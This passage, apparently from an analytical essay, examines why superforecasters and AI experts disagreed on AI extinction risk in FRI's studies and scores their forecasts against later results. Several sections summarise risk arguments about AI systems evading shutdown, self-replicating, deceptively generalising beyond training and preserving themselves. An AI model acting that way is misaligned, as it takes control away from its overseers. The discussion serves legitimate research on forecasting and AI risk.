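Arguments are a different sort of evidence from test results, though, because their weight depends on whether a forecaster would have heard them even if their conclusion were false. Suppose a superforecaster thinks there is a 90% chance that AI experts would be worried if AI were going to kill everyone, and a 60% chance that they would be worried if it were not, because people who worry about AI tend to go into the field. The experts' worry then has a likelihood ratio of only 1.5, and should raise the superforecaster's forecast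 from 0.38% to 0.57%. An expert can likewise reason that if superforecasters would stay calm about any unprecedented danger, real or not, their calm is weak evidence about AI.

Alexander lowered his own forecast of extinction by AI from 33% to between 20% and 25% after seeing that both camps' forecasts were far lower. A change of that size corresponds to evidence 1.5 to 2 times as likely if AI does not cause extinction as if it does. He wrote that he would have lowered his forecast further if McCluskey had not described the arguments the sceptics used, which Alexander had long since dismissed. He is only one blogger, but his reasoning shows how debate can make people change their forecasts less. They may give some weight to a forecast from a stranger with a good record, then give it less after hearing unconvincing reasons for it.

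The participants could also have deferred to other people's estimates before the debate began. FRI's background material included seven published estimates, four of which were 5%, but the superforecasters still ended with a median of 0.38%. They had evidently seen these estimates and chosen to give them little weight.

### The explanation in the published paper

In their 2025 paper, Karger and colleagues write that the lack of movement would be puzzling if the participants were Bayesian agents patiently looking for subtle clues about the distant future, but less so if they were "boundedly rational", meaning that they reasoned with limited time and attention. Such people look for evidence that confirms what they already think, and the paper suggests that they do so more freely as the risk of embarrassing feedback falls. Unlike a forecast of next year's inflation, a forecast of extinction by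 2100 can't be checked while the argument is still going on.

Two measurements support this account. The participants most convinced of the risk from AI made particularly extreme forecasts about the distant future but not the near future. They also overestimated other people's long-range forecasts of AI risk.

If fear of being proved wrong holds people back, it should do so on questions that will be settled soon, and the first measurement fits that. It also fits a simpler explanation, which is that some people may believe AI will be dangerous only once it passes a level it won't reach for decades. They would have no reason to make unusual forecasts about computing costs in 2024 or test scores in 2030, so they would be moderate about the near future and alarmed about the far future without any bias. Karger takes a view close to this in the interview with Rodriguez and Harris. He describes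 comparing the third of the sample most worried about AI with the third least worried, and finding hardly any short-run questions on which their medians differed much. He explains that the short-run questions track very specific indicators, which have little to do with how AI, its risks and regulation will develop over 50 to 100 years.

A better test would compare how much people moved on questions with early answers and on questions with distant ones. If distant feedback lets people hold on to their views, the camps should have drawn together on the early questions and stayed apart on the others. FRI could not make this comparison. Karger says that the project had 45 shorter-run questions, but that getting people to forecast them at both the start and the end did not work well, and the data were too thin to measure convergence. He calls this a flaw of the project. The claim that remote feedback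 caused the deadlock is therefore an interpretation of the two measured findings about the worried participants.

The second measurement is harder to dismiss, and it bears on Aumann's condition of common knowledge. Psychologists have long known that people tend to overestimate how common their own opinions are. A forecaster who puts the risk at 20% and thinks most others say 10% will not feel like an outlier, and so will feel little pressure to ask why the others differ. But this finding concerns the most worried participants, so it cannot explain why the superforecasters did not change their minds. Their forecasts for 2100 were as safe from early refutation as the experts' were.

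The payments may have made the problem worse. None of the prizes required anyone to change their own estimate for 2100. A superforecaster could correctly predict the AI experts' median, collect the prize and still put the risk at 0.38%. The prizes gave participants a reason to understand each other, but much less reason to change their minds than being shown to be wrong would have.

### What participants blamed

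Several participants have written about why so few forecasts changed. Their accounts are anecdotal, as each person saw only one or two teams, and people with complaints are probably more likely to write than people who were content. But the accounts describe things that FRI's statistics could not capture.

Peter McCluskey, the unusually worried superforecaster, thought the organisers had spread the persuasion too thinly over 59 questions. He would have ignored most of them to concentrate on a few cruxes. Rough arithmetic supports his view. A participant who put in the advertised minimum of 36 to 48 hours and divided it equally among the questions would have had 37 to 49 minutes for each, including time to read what everyone else had written. Keeping to the 15 assigned questions would have allowed two or three hours each. Another participant found a note from the time showing that a single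 initial forecast about pandemics had taken about 90 minutes. The biology expert also thought fewer questions would have been better, and admitted to simply going along with everyone else's AI forecasts.

Others blamed the format. Damien Laird wrote that he had had many conversations in which both people learned something and updated their beliefs, but perhaps never in a comment thread where people replied at different times. Throughout the tournament he wanted to set up a chat server and calls to dig into assumptions and disagreements, though he accepted that this would have been hard to organise and would have made the communication much harder to analyse. His biggest open question afterwards was how much better the results would have been with richer ways of working together.

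The participant with the 90-minute forecast wrote that feedback from teammates often took more than a week, by which time they had forgotten the subject and had only their own notes to go by. Other people's notes seemed hasty and took effort to read. Teams of three to five might have been more engaging than a dozen mostly anonymous usernames. Anonymity was meant to hinder collusion, but it also weakens the mechanism in Aumann's theorem, because a probability is informative only to someone who has a reason to trust the person behind it. A forecast of 3% from an unknown username is less informative than the same forecast from someone who builds AI systems.

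These complaints imply that a longer and better-run discussion would have produced more agreement. In 2023, FRI held a smaller follow-up debate on AI alone, which gave 22 people more time and closer contact. Karger says it produced very little convergence, so he rejects poor engagement as the explanation. The follow-up is strong evidence that the 2022 format was not the main obstacle. The format may still have done some harm, because FRI picked the follow-up participants for their strong disagreement, and they may have been harder to persuade than the average superforecaster or expert in 2022.

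### Who was left to persuade

One problem was dropout. In the discussion under FRI's announcement, a reader cited the report's dropout rates of 19% for superforecasters and 51% for experts. The reader guessed that forecasting for months on top of a day job is a strange choice for an expert, while superforecasters have already built an identity around it.

The final medians must include forecasts from people who had dropped out. If 19% of the 89 superforecasters left, about 72 remained, yet the final medians for extinction by AI cover 88 superforecasters and 29 of the 32 AI experts. Some of the people who dropped out may have left before the teams merged, so the other camp would have had no chance to persuade them.

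Dropout would make persuasion look weaker than it was, but not by enough to hide a large effect. Suppose half the experts left early, the other half stayed and cut their forecasts by 50%, and the two groups were similar at the start. The overall median would fall from 3% to about 2.1%, compared with 1.5% if everyone had stayed and been equally persuaded. FRI would have noticed a fall to 2.1%. It also reported that even the most active participants, who had not dropped out, rarely changed their minds, which also suggests that persuasion was weak.

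The losses also left superforecasters far outnumbering AI experts on the merged teams. If AI experts left at the same rate as other experts, and FRI had divided them evenly among the nine merged teams, each team would have ended with fewer than two AI experts and about eight superforecasters. That fits McCluskey's experience. He did not notice anyone with substantial machine learning expertise, and felt that he knew as much about AI risk as any of the specialists he dealt with, though he was aware of only a small fraction of the 169 participants. If many superforecasters hardly heard an AI expert argue, it is less surprising that the experts' arguments did not move them.

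Not everyone who stayed contributed. One person dropped out after the first discussion stage because no one in the team, including that person, had started a discussion. Another recalled that by the time superforecasters and experts met, everybody had been taking part for months and the organisers no longer required activity on the forum, as they had in the first team stage, but added that other causes mattered more than this loss of energy. A third recalled that most of the best discussions came at the later stages, so teams evidently differed a good deal.

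A few participants may have been impossible to persuade because they put the probability of extinction at literally zero. Bayes' rule multiplies the prior by the strength of the evidence, so a prior of zero stays zero. One participant recalled a teammate who said that human extinction was impossible unless God decided to end the world. Seven participants gave extinction by AI a probability of exactly zero, which is too few to account for the median even if they all meant it literally.

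### Loyalty to a camp and memories of old hype

The participant who mentioned the loss of energy also wondered whether strong team identities had fed "tribal stubbornness" on both sides. Such loyalties had time to form, because superforecasters and experts spent the second stage in separate teams before FRI merged them. The superforecasters' spread on AI timelines could have narrowed because they listened mainly to one another, because a few of them corrected careless first answers, or because they all learned the same facts. No group of superforecasters went on talking only among themselves, so we cannot separate the effects of loyalty and learning, and the tribal explanation remains a guess.

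There is better evidence, though only anecdotal, of what each side thought of the other. McCluskey thought many superforecasters got their picture of AI from headlines and reports for laymen. A participant who largely shared his criticism of the tournament, but said he came to it from the opposite direction, found that most of the people worried about AI had only a surface-level understanding of machine learning and had not engaged with the substantial critiques of their position. If both men were right about the people they met, each side had some reason to discount the other's forecasts. Aumann's theorem would then not apply, because it requires each person to regard the other as a competent reasoner.

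McCluskey thought the main obstacle to changing minds about AI was the history of technology predictions. He wrote that someone who follows AI from a distance would see 75 years of exaggeration, during which it always seemed about 30 years away. The sceptics also remembered that other technologies, such as the internet, had affected economic growth less than enthusiasts predicted, so they presumed that whoever predicts the biggest effects from a new technology tends to be wrong. McCluskey argued that AI had gone from overstated to understated within a few years, but he conceded that industries rarely make such a switch.

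This presumption lowers forecasts and also leads forecasters to discount new arguments. Excited claims about AI were common in the decades when they were false, so each new one has a likelihood ratio close to one, and even a hundred of them add up to little evidence. This is rational as long as the forecaster is still willing to look at other kinds of evidence. McCluskey writes that he never found a way to get the sceptics to look closely enough to understand why he disagreed. His main success was with someone who found it very mysterious how an AI could understand causality. He pointed this person to the work of Judea Pearl, a computer scientist who developed a mathematics of cause and effect, and the person came to imagine that the problem might be solvable. McCluskey suspected that the same person had other, similar doubts that they never got round to discussing.

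FRI's data suggest that memories of past AI hype can explain only part of the superforecasters' doubt. According to a passage McCluskey quotes, apparently from FRI's report, an expected "AI winter", or slowdown in technical progress, was not the main reason superforecasters doubted the risk, and the two groups largely agreed about test scores in 2030. But a sceptic can accept the forecast scores and still reject what enthusiasts infer from them. McCluskey suggests that much of the disagreement was over whether rising scores reflect systems tuned to narrow tasks or growing general intelligence.

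McCluskey wanted to settle this by measuring the fraction of human cognition that the most general AI system could replace at a given time. His impression was that this fraction had risen from under 1% a decade earlier to around 10% in 2022, and that its growth was faster than linear. He never found solid evidence for that impression, and he had much less to persuade doubters with in the summer of 2022 than he would have had a year later.

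## What did later studies find about the sources of the disagreement?

In April and May 2023, FRI ran a second, much smaller study to find the sources of the disagreement about AI. It was an adversarial collaboration, in which opponents show that they can state each other's views fairly and look together for evidence that would change their minds. Rosenberg and colleagues ran it and published their report in March 2024.

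FRI chose the 11 "sceptics" from the tournament's participants. Each had put extinction by AI below 1%, written good rationales and worked well with others. Nine were superforecasters and two were domain experts. The 11 "concerned" participants were AI safety researchers and generalists who knew the subject, and several had strong public records in short-range forecasting. FRI expected all of them to put the risk above 10%. It found them through staff at Open Philanthropy, the foundation that paid for the study, and then through a wider search.

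These camps started with medians of 0.1% and 25%, a ratio of 250, compared with about eight between the tournament's superforecasters and AI experts. Such committed opponents may disagree for different reasons than a typical superforecaster and a typical AI expert do.

FRI paid participants by the hour for eight weeks. The sceptics read a series of essays on AI by Holden Karnofsky, who was then at Open Philanthropy, and could question specialists in AI risk in three seminars. Both camps argued on an online forum. Every two weeks, each person had a video call with someone from the other camp, usually with a moderator, and the two had to summarise each other's views. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31.

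The main task was to find cruxes, defined in this study as events that might happen by 2030 and would shift people's forecasts for 2100. Participants and staff came up with about 250 ideas. FRI also considered suggestions from its Conditional Trees project. That project, written up in 2024, used AI experts' forecasts to build a tree of linked questions that would be as informative as possible about AI risk. Participants spent about ten minutes on each of 33 of the questions and about an hour on each of four. They estimated how likely each event was, and how likely an AI catastrophe would be if the event happened.

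### Existential catastrophe instead of extinction

The collaboration did not use the tournament's definition of extinction. Participants forecast whether AI would cause an *existential catastrophe* by 2100, meaning one of two things:

- Humanity goes extinct.
- Humanity suffers an "unrecoverable collapse" that begins before 2100. For at least a million years, either the world economy produces less than $1 trillion a year in 2022 dollars (about 1% of its 2022 output) or the population stays below one million.

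This definition is broader than the tournament's threshold of 5,000 survivors because several hundred thousand people could be left, but narrower because the collapse has to last. If a plague left 4,000 people whose descendants repopulated the Earth, the tournament would have counted it as extinction, but it would not be an existential catastrophe under the new definition. Neither the new definition nor the tournament's thresholds include an AI takeover that most people survive.

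| Existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 | Sceptics, start | Sceptics, end | Concerned, start | Concerned, end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Median | 0.10% | 0.12% | 25% | 20% |
| Mean | 0.54% | 0.46% | 28.4% | 23.8% |
| Lowest | 0.0000001% | 0.0001% | 4% | 2.4% |
| Highest | 3% | 2% | 65% | 55% |

Six concerned participants lowered their forecasts and none raised them. Three of the six were reacting to the growing political attention to AI rather than to the debate. A fourth had moved some probability from existential catastrophe to an AI takeover, so had not necessarily become more hopeful about AI. Among the sceptics, five raised their forecasts and four lowered them.

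The participants also forecast the chance that AI would kill more than 60% of humanity within a five-year period. The median was 32% in the concerned group and 1% among the sceptics. Dividing the final forecasts for existential catastrophe by these figures suggests that the concerned group thought such a disaster would end in existential catastrophe about 60% of the time, and the sceptics about 12%. The difficulty of killing the last survivors therefore explains more of the disagreement here than it did in the tournament. But the medians still differed by a factor of 32 on an event that would leave up to three billion people alive.

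### Did the two sides understand each other?

Some readers of the tournament's results suspected that the superforecasters had not properly understood the case for AI risk. To test this, FRI asked everyone at the end of the study for the three best arguments on each side and compared the answers.

Each side understood the other's main arguments well. The concerned participants knew that the sceptics thought extinction would take many unlikely steps, that killing everyone is hard and that the case for AI risk was mostly theoretical. The sceptics could explain the difficulty of alignment, the commercial pressure on developers and instrumental convergence. They also listed the need to take precautions against a disaster this large, even if it is unlikely, far more often than the concerned participants did.

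Rosenberg and colleagues call this moderate evidence against misunderstanding as the main cause, which seems right. But a person can repeat an argument correctly without appreciating its strength, and some participants on both sides said the other camp had misread them. Seven sceptics were satisfied with the other group and one was dissatisfied, while six concerned participants were satisfied and three were dissatisfied. The hours were also uneven, as the sceptics studied the concerned camp's literature but the concerned participants had no comparable reading list from the sceptics. The study is therefore a better test of whether the sceptics needed more exposure to the other side's arguments than of whether the concerned participants did.

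### How much could events by 2030 settle?

If the camps differed mainly about the next few years, they could wait and see who was right. FRI measured how far each question would help with a quantity called the value of information, which is the average change in belief that a forecaster expects from learning the answer. Suppose a forecaster puts existential catastrophe at p, thinks the crux event has probability c, and would move to p₁ if it happened and p₀ if it did not. The published figures fit the formula

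value = c · D(p₁, p) + (1 − c) · D(p₀, p)

where D(q, p) = q log(q/p) + (1 − q) log((1 − q)/(1 − p)), with logarithms to base 10. D is zero if the forecast does not move. FRI chose a logarithmic measure because it thinks a move from 0.1% to 0.2% often matters more than one from 15% to 18%.

In the report's example, Alice sees a 20% chance of existential catastrophe. She thinks there is a 35% chance that AI will show by 2030 that it can copy itself and avoid shutdown. She would raise her forecast of catastrophe to 28% if it did and lower it to 15.7% if it did not. The formula gives this crux a value of 0.0045, about 2% of the 0.217 she would get from learning for certain whether the catastrophe will happen. That was typical of the concerned camp's better questions. Even when FRI picked the best question for each person separately, the median value was only 5.3% of the maximum for the concerned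 camp and 9.5% for the sceptics.

This table gives median answers for some of the events:

| Event by 2030 | Chance: concerned | Chance: sceptics | Forecast if it happens: concerned | Forecast if it happens: sceptics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluators find that AI can replicate, gain resources and evade shutdown | 25% | 1% | 25% | 1% |
| Median tournament superforecaster puts extinction by AI at 5% or more | 30% | 5% | 28% | 1% |
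| Three of five named alignment researchers halve their risk estimates | 20% | 3% | 6% | 0.10% |
| A solution to alignment that works in principle | 5% | 5% | 2% | 0.10% |
| Declared war between major powers lasting a year | 11.5% | 2% | 40% | 0.20% |
| International agreement pausing AI development for six months | 5% | 3% | 9% | 0.09% |

The question about evaluators did the most to bring the camps together. It asked whether METR (then called ARC Evals), which tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, or a similar group would conclude by the end of 2030 that leading models could do all three things "in the wild". FRI illustrates its effect with the median pair for this question, a sceptic and a concerned participant given the aliases Blake and Yael.

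| | Blake | Yael | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Now | 0.20% | 22.9% | 22.7 |
| If evaluators find the abilities | 0.22% | 30.5% | 30.3 |
| If they do not | 0.196% | 19.4% | 19.2 |

Blake put the chance of such a finding at 15% and Yael at 31.5%. FRI took the geometric mean of their odds, which gives 22%. The gap would be 30.3 points with the finding and 19.2 without it, so the expected gap is about 21.7 points, one point less than now. Rosenberg and colleagues give 21.48, a reduction of 5.35%, apparently because they measure disagreement on a logarithmic scale.

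A yes would push Blake and Yael further apart. They converge on average only because a no is more likely and would reassure Yael a little. Yael herself would expect no convergence. If her own 31.5% probability of a yes is used in place of 22%, the expected gap is still 22.7 points, because consistent forecasters cannot expect their own forecasts to move in a particular direction. The expected convergence of one point comes entirely from Blake's lower probability of a yes.

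The sceptics' low starting forecasts also limit how much they can expect the answer to any question to change their views. Someone who forecasts 0.1% cannot consistently think there is more than a 10% chance that they will move to 1%, because the average of their possible future forecasts would then be above 0.1%.

The camps would respond differently if at least three of five well-known alignment researchers halved their estimates of the risk by 2030. The median concerned participant's estimate would fall to 6%, while the median sceptic's would not change. One sceptic said he saw little reason to follow these researchers if they changed their minds, since their reasoning had not convinced him so far. For each camp, the most informative question was whether people like themselves would change their minds. FRI thinks the most likely reason is that participants would take such a change as a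 sign of important new information, though deference to their own circle could produce the same answers.

Several popular topics were nearly useless as cruxes. Learning whether American economic growth would average 4% to 2030, whether AI would become a partisan issue or whether the US government would require tests before deployment would not have changed the median participant's forecast in either camp. The median concerned participant gave a 43% chance that the world economy would grow by more than 15% in some year by 2070, and the median sceptic gave 2%. Ten of the 22 participants thought such growth would make existential catastrophe more likely, eight thought it would reduce the likelihood and four saw no difference. Those eight argued that an economy growing that fast would show that people could control powerful AI.

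In this group, disagreement about 2030 did not account for much of the disagreement about 2100. This doesn't prove that the next few years are irrelevant. Participants forecast most questions in ten minutes, FRI never asked how they would react if several surprising events happened together, and better questions may exist.

### Alignment and society's response

FRI counts two of the subjects that the tournament's rationales had treated thinly, alignment and institutional response, among the main sources of disagreement.

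On alignment, the camps disagreed about how likely a capable AI was to end up with a goal that gives it a reason to kill everyone. The sceptics accepted that this was possible but saw no reason to think it likely. They argued that an AI might have any of a huge number of goals and might be indifferent to people, and that people who are indifferent to cockroaches do not set out to exterminate them. They also argued that deception and violence use up resources and invite retaliation. Some sceptics expected AI systems to absorb human values from training on human data, which would make training a model and aligning it largely the same work.

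Like the worried members of the tournament's teams, the concerned participants answered that AI could kill people without any hostility, through instrumental convergence and side effects. They doubted that limited goals would help much, because even an AI with a modest aim may act to protect that aim from interference. They also disputed that training would pass on human values. One compared a model to a person who predicts what an animal will do without thinking like the animal. Such a model could copy human behaviour throughout its training and then act very differently in an unfamiliar situation. Another argument was that even if most developers built carefully restrained systems, someone would eventually build an unrestrained one, and the safe systems' restraints would keep them from preventing this.

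The concerned camp's forecasts depended much more on whether alignment would be solved than the sceptics' did. Both camps put a 5% chance on a solution by 2030 that experts chosen by the concerned camp would accept in principle. Given such a solution, the concerned camp's median forecast would fall to 2%, while the sceptics' would stay at 0.10%. For the concerned camp, almost all the danger depended on alignment being unsolved. The sceptics apparently did not think that avoiding disaster depended on solving it, so explaining the difficulty of alignment to them at greater length would probably not have reduced the disagreement.

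The sceptics trusted society more than the concerned participants did. They argued that dangers would become visible before they became critical, as with other technologies, and that good guardrails would help a lot even if imperfect. They expected new technology to spread slowly, leaving time for corrections. The median sceptic also put a 20.4% chance on people developing powerful AI by 2100 without deploying it widely, because of cost, a collective decision or something else. The median concerned participant put the chance at 4%. Concerned participants pointed to competition between companies and between countries, and one called the leading laboratories reckless for skipping easy safety measures.

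But the sceptics did not expect more legislation than the concerned camp did. They put the chance that the US government would require testing by 2030 at 10%, against 80% for the concerned participants, and the chance of an international AI safety body that included both the United States and China at 15%, against 25%. On an hour-long question about AI regulation, however, the sceptics' median was higher, at 50% to 36%. Their confidence must have rested much more on engineers, ordinary caution and the slow pace of change than on new laws.

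The two camps even agreed that their forecasts should be about a third lower if regulation passed. In the hour-long question, the concerned median was 18% if the regulation passed and 28% if it did not, and the sceptical medians were 0.10% and 0.14%. These differences don't measure the effect of the law itself, because most participants also considered what kind of world would pass it. For example, a government might legislate because AI had already become frightening.

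The answers about warnings were ambiguous in the same way. If evaluators found AI systems able to copy themselves and escape shutdown, some concerned participants would worry more because powerful AI would be arriving sooner. Others would worry less because a test had caught the problem. One sceptic also expected such a finding to make people work harder on safety. If AI killed growing numbers of people in two separate incidents by 2030, the median forecast among concerned participants would move to 37% on the ten-minute version of the question and 17% on the hour-long one. Even these well-informed participants evidently had not settled whether a disaster would prompt people to act or show that they had already lost control.

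### The next thousand years

The sceptics also expected AI to become powerful. Their median probability that AI would outperform people in more than 95% of economically relevant mental work by 2100 was 90%, compared with 88% in the concerned camp. The two camps disagreed about what would happen afterwards. The median forecast for when AI would replace humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045 among concerned participants and 2450 among sceptics. Three of the 11 sceptics said this would never happen.

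The sceptics gave several reasons for expecting centuries between these two points. They thought some important tasks would still need people, as happened with self-driving cars. Robots would lag behind software, and an AI would need physical abilities to gain control of physical resources. AI might also run out of useful training data. Some sceptics expected AI to remain a tool, or humans and machines to merge gradually.

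At a participant's suggestion, FRI then asked about a broader set of harms over a longer period. These included extinction by AI through misuse, intent or accident, the loss of half the world's population, and people's average rating of their own lives falling below 4 out of 10.

| When AI first causes one of these harms | Concerned | Sceptics |
|---|---|---|
| Before 2100 | 35% | 7.6% |
| 2100 to 2200 | 3% | 12% |
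| 2200 to 3023 | 1% | 20% |
| Not in the next thousand years | 60% | 70% |

In the last row, the implied chance of severe harm is 40% for the concerned camp and 30% for the sceptics. (Medians for separate periods need not add up to the median for the whole.) *Why experts and forecasters disagree about AI risk* (2024), a newsletter item from the careers charity 80,000 Hours, opens with this finding.

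The two groups agree less than they appear to. The median sceptic gave a 70% chance of avoiding all these harms, which was higher than the answers of at least three-quarters of the concerned participants. The harms also differ greatly, so two people could both say 35% while one fears extinction in 2040 and the other fears widespread misery in the 28th century. Nobody has a record of accurate forecasts over a thousand years.

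Forecasts of extinction by 2100 are a poor measure of how much harm the sceptics expect from AI. In the survey, each camp's medians for the three kinds of extinction add up to about 15.5% for the concerned participants and 0.06% for the sceptics, a ratio of more than 250. For the whole set of harms by the same date, the ratio is less than five. Extinction makes up nearly half of the harm that the concerned camp expected this century, but less than a hundredth of what the sceptics expected. Several sceptics objected to being thought unconcerned, and one wrote, "I think for us a 1% risk is a high risk."

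In the discussion under the summary of the Forecasting Research Institute's study, one reader also criticized the focus on extinction. This reader's estimates otherwise resembled the concerned camp's, but they thought extinction was about five times less likely than extremely bad outcomes in general, and found the emphasis on it confusing and possibly misleading. Nor could the reader tell whether AI would count as having replaced humans as the main force in the world if people deferred to AI advisers that faithfully served them, gradually turned themselves into machines, or deliberately chose AI successors. Participants could reasonably answer differently in each case, so some of the 405 years between the camps' dates for this may come from different readings of the question.

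FRI concedes that its definition of an AI takeover may not match people's intuitions about good and bad futures. Participants also complained about the wording of the shorter-range questions. One concerned participant said their forecast on the evaluators' question would vary massively depending on what counted as resisting shutdown. Others might have assumed a looser definition and so found a yes less alarming.

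### Different starting assumptions

Rosenberg and colleagues also suggest that much of the disagreement is about more than AI. The sceptics started from the observation that the world usually changes slowly, which made rapid extinction seem unlikely to them. The concerned participants started from what happened to other species when humans arrived, such as the large mammals that disappeared from most continents.

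The camps also disagreed about the default outcome. Sceptics thought extinction would require many things to go wrong, while concerned participants thought survival would require many things to go right. As a hypothetical example, if extinction needs four independent events that each have a 20% chance, its probability is 0.2⁴, or 0.16%. If survival needs four independent successes that each have a 90% chance, the probability of extinction is 1 − 0.9⁴, or 34%. Every step can seem reasonable in both calculations, but the results are about as far apart as the two camps' forecasts.

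Neither list of steps is clearly the right one, and the camps judged such reasoning differently. The concerned participants gave weight to theoretical arguments with several stages, while the sceptics doubted that these were useful for forecasting and wanted to see an AI actually do something dangerous. That would explain why an evaluation result could change the median sceptic's forecast tenfold, but a solution on paper could not change it at all.

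This explanation is harder to test than the others, because a forecaster's way of reasoning cannot be scored in 2030. FRI also noticed hints of personality differences. The sceptics spent longer on each question and met deadlines more often, and some early readers guessed that the concerned participants might be more open to new experience. Each camp had only 11 people, so these are only ideas for further study.

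### Unfamiliarity among AI researchers

The collaboration could not show why AI researchers outside these circles disagree. A survey published two years later, *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025), offers a different explanation. It covered 111 people with graduate training or professional experience in machine learning. Two-thirds were academics, 16% worked in industry and 9% were AI safety researchers. They rated how well they knew several technical terms, then how strongly they agreed with nine statements about AI risk.

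The respondents' answers formed two clusters. Some saw AI as a controllable tool, believing that future systems would have no goals of their own, that people could always switch them off, and that the catastrophic risks were overstated. Others saw it as an agent that might develop a drive to preserve itself. Respondents less familiar with the safety literature leaned towards the tool view. Among those familiar with scalable oversight, the problem of supervising AI systems more capable than their supervisors, 15% agreed that people can always turn off a badly behaved AI, compared with 41% of the rest.

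Many respondents did not know basic terms in AI safety. About 63% had either never heard of "instrumental convergence" or had only heard of it. The abstract gives 21% as the share who had heard of the term, but in the detailed results 21% is the share who knew it well or fairly well. Field concludes that some scepticism may come more from unfamiliarity with safety research than from disagreement with it.

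The evidence for that conclusion is weak. The correlation between knowing about instrumental convergence and thinking that others overstate the catastrophic risks was −0.23, so familiarity accounts for only about 5% of the variation in opinion. Causation could also run the other way, since people who worry about AI have more reason to read about its dangers, and safety researchers do so as part of their job. The few safety researchers were both the best informed and the most worried, so they alone may have produced part of the correlation. Field also found that the more worried respondents knew slightly less about ordinary machine learning, which a critic could use to argue that worry comes from knowing less.

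Field emailed 1,090 people and about 10% replied, so people who already cared about AI safety may have been more likely to reply. Only 87 respondents reached the final third of the questionnaire. Midway through, each of them read one randomly chosen passage, which was one of three warnings about technology or a news article that did not mention existential risk. The warnings changed opinions only slightly, and Field could not distinguish the changes from chance.

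The 11 sceptics in FRI's study spent a median of 80 hours on it, which is a better test of whether knowledge changes minds than a few minutes of reading. They could explain instrumental convergence to the people who believed in it, yet their median forecast rose by 0.02 percentage points. Unfamiliarity with the arguments may help to explain why many machine-learning researchers are unconcerned about the risk, but it cannot explain why these sceptics were.

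## How have the forecasts held up since 2022?

By the middle of 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute could compare forecasts with outcomes for 38 of the tournament's 172 questions. These covered bioweapons, nuclear weapons, renewable energy, carbon capture and AI. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate overall, and that both underestimated progress in AI.

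### Accuracy across all subjects

The 38 questions had no common unit. Errors on the price of hydrogen were in dollars per kilogram and errors on a mathematics test were in points, while other questions asked whether an event would happen. To compare groups on one scale, FRI expresses differences in accuracy in standard deviations, which measure how widely individual scores spread around the average.

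Superforecasters and experts answering questions in their own fields had nearly identical scores. The tournament's most accurate group was only 0.18 standard deviations ahead of its least accurate, which is the distance from the 50th percentile to the 57th on a bell curve. That gap could easily be chance. A sample of educated members of the public scored 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant, which would put them at about the 3rd percentile of the tournament.

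However, two simple rules did at least as well as the typical participant. One predicts no change, and the other extends the current trend. FRI explains that many questions concerned unlikely events that did not happen or quantities that change slowly. For example, someone who always predicts that no country will use a nuclear weapon in the next two years will usually score very well without knowing anything about nuclear weapons.

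The median of participants' forecasts was about one standard deviation more accurate than the typical participant's forecast, roughly the difference between the 50th and 84th percentiles. There is weak evidence that the median beat the no-change rule, but it did not beat the trend line.

### The AI questions

Trend lines and no-change rules work badly when progress speeds up, as it did in AI. FRI calculated how much probability each group had given to the results that AI systems achieved on four questions. Three were about test scores: MATH (problems from school mathematics competitions), MMLU (multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects) and QuALITY (questions about long passages of text). The fourth asked when an AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad, the leading contest for school pupils. In July 2025 OpenAI and Google DeepMind each announced a system that had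 solved five of that year's six problems, enough for gold.

| Result that occurred | Superforecasters' probability | AI experts' probability | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% | 2.3 |
| Score on MMLU | 7.2% | 25% | 3.5 |
| Score on QuALITY | 20.1% | 43.5% | 2.2 |
| Olympiad gold by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% | 3.7 |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% | 2.5 |

Participants had forecast ranges of test scores, so the first three rows presumably show the probability they gave to a score at least as high as the one achieved.

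Even with good forecasts, 9% events sometimes happen, so one result proves little, but four together are stronger evidence. If the superforecasters' probabilities had been right and the four results independent, all four would have occurred together about once in 32,000 tries, compared with once in 500 under the AI experts' probabilities. But the results were not independent, because the same improvements in language models raised all the scores. If a single cause had determined all four, the chance of them all occurring would have equalled the chance of the least likely one, which was 2.3% for the superforecasters and 8.6% for the AI experts. The results therefore favour the AI experts' view of AI progress over the superforecasters' by a factor between 4 and 65. This is evidence about how fast AI is progressing and does not directly concern how dangerous it is.

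The AI experts, with their somewhat earlier dates, were closer to the truth on these questions, though still too cautious.

Climate experts overestimated progress in green technology by more than superforecasters did. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, while the median superforecaster had predicted $4.50 and the median expert $3.50. Machines that capture carbon dioxide from the air removed 0.01 million tonnes that year, compared with the 0.32 million that superforecasters had expected and the 0.60 million that experts had expected. Specialists expected faster change than superforecasters in both AI and green technology, which made them more accurate on AI and less accurate on green technology. Such errors cancelling out may be part of the reason the two groups were about equally accurate overall.

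### The cost of the largest training run

The tournament also asked how much developers would spend on computing for the largest AI experiment by the end of 2024, 2030 and 2050. *XPT forecasts on some Direct Approach model inputs* gives the question's wording and compares the answers with the assumptions of a model of AI timelines. The superforecasters' median for 2024 was about $35 million, while Ajeya Cotra's model of AI timelines had assumed $1 billion by 2025.

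The superforecasters' figure was already too low before the tournament closed, though only people at OpenAI could have known. OpenAI finished training GPT-4 in August 2022, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, later said the model had cost more than $100 million. That amount may include more than the computing for the final training run. Later models cost even more. Stanford University's AI Index put the computing for Google's Gemini Ultra, announced in December 2023, at about $190 million.

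The trend team 341 cited pointed to $200 billion by 2023 or 2024, which was roughly a thousand times too high. Growth did slow relative to that trend, but the level was still several times higher than the superforecasters expected.

Debate generally left forecasts unchanged, but this question was a small exception. Experts began with much higher forecasts of spending than the superforecasters and lowered them during the discussions, while the superforecasters raised theirs a little. This narrowed the gap between the two groups, but the experts' original forecasts were closer to what has happened since.

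### Whether forecasters have improved

Forecasters have done better over shorter periods. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* scores a separate survey in which participants predicted, about a year ahead, the best results AI systems would reach by the end of 2025.

| Test | Score at the time | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (open-ended machine-learning problems) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
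| SWE-Bench Verified (faults in real software) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity contests) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (simple computer tasks) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |

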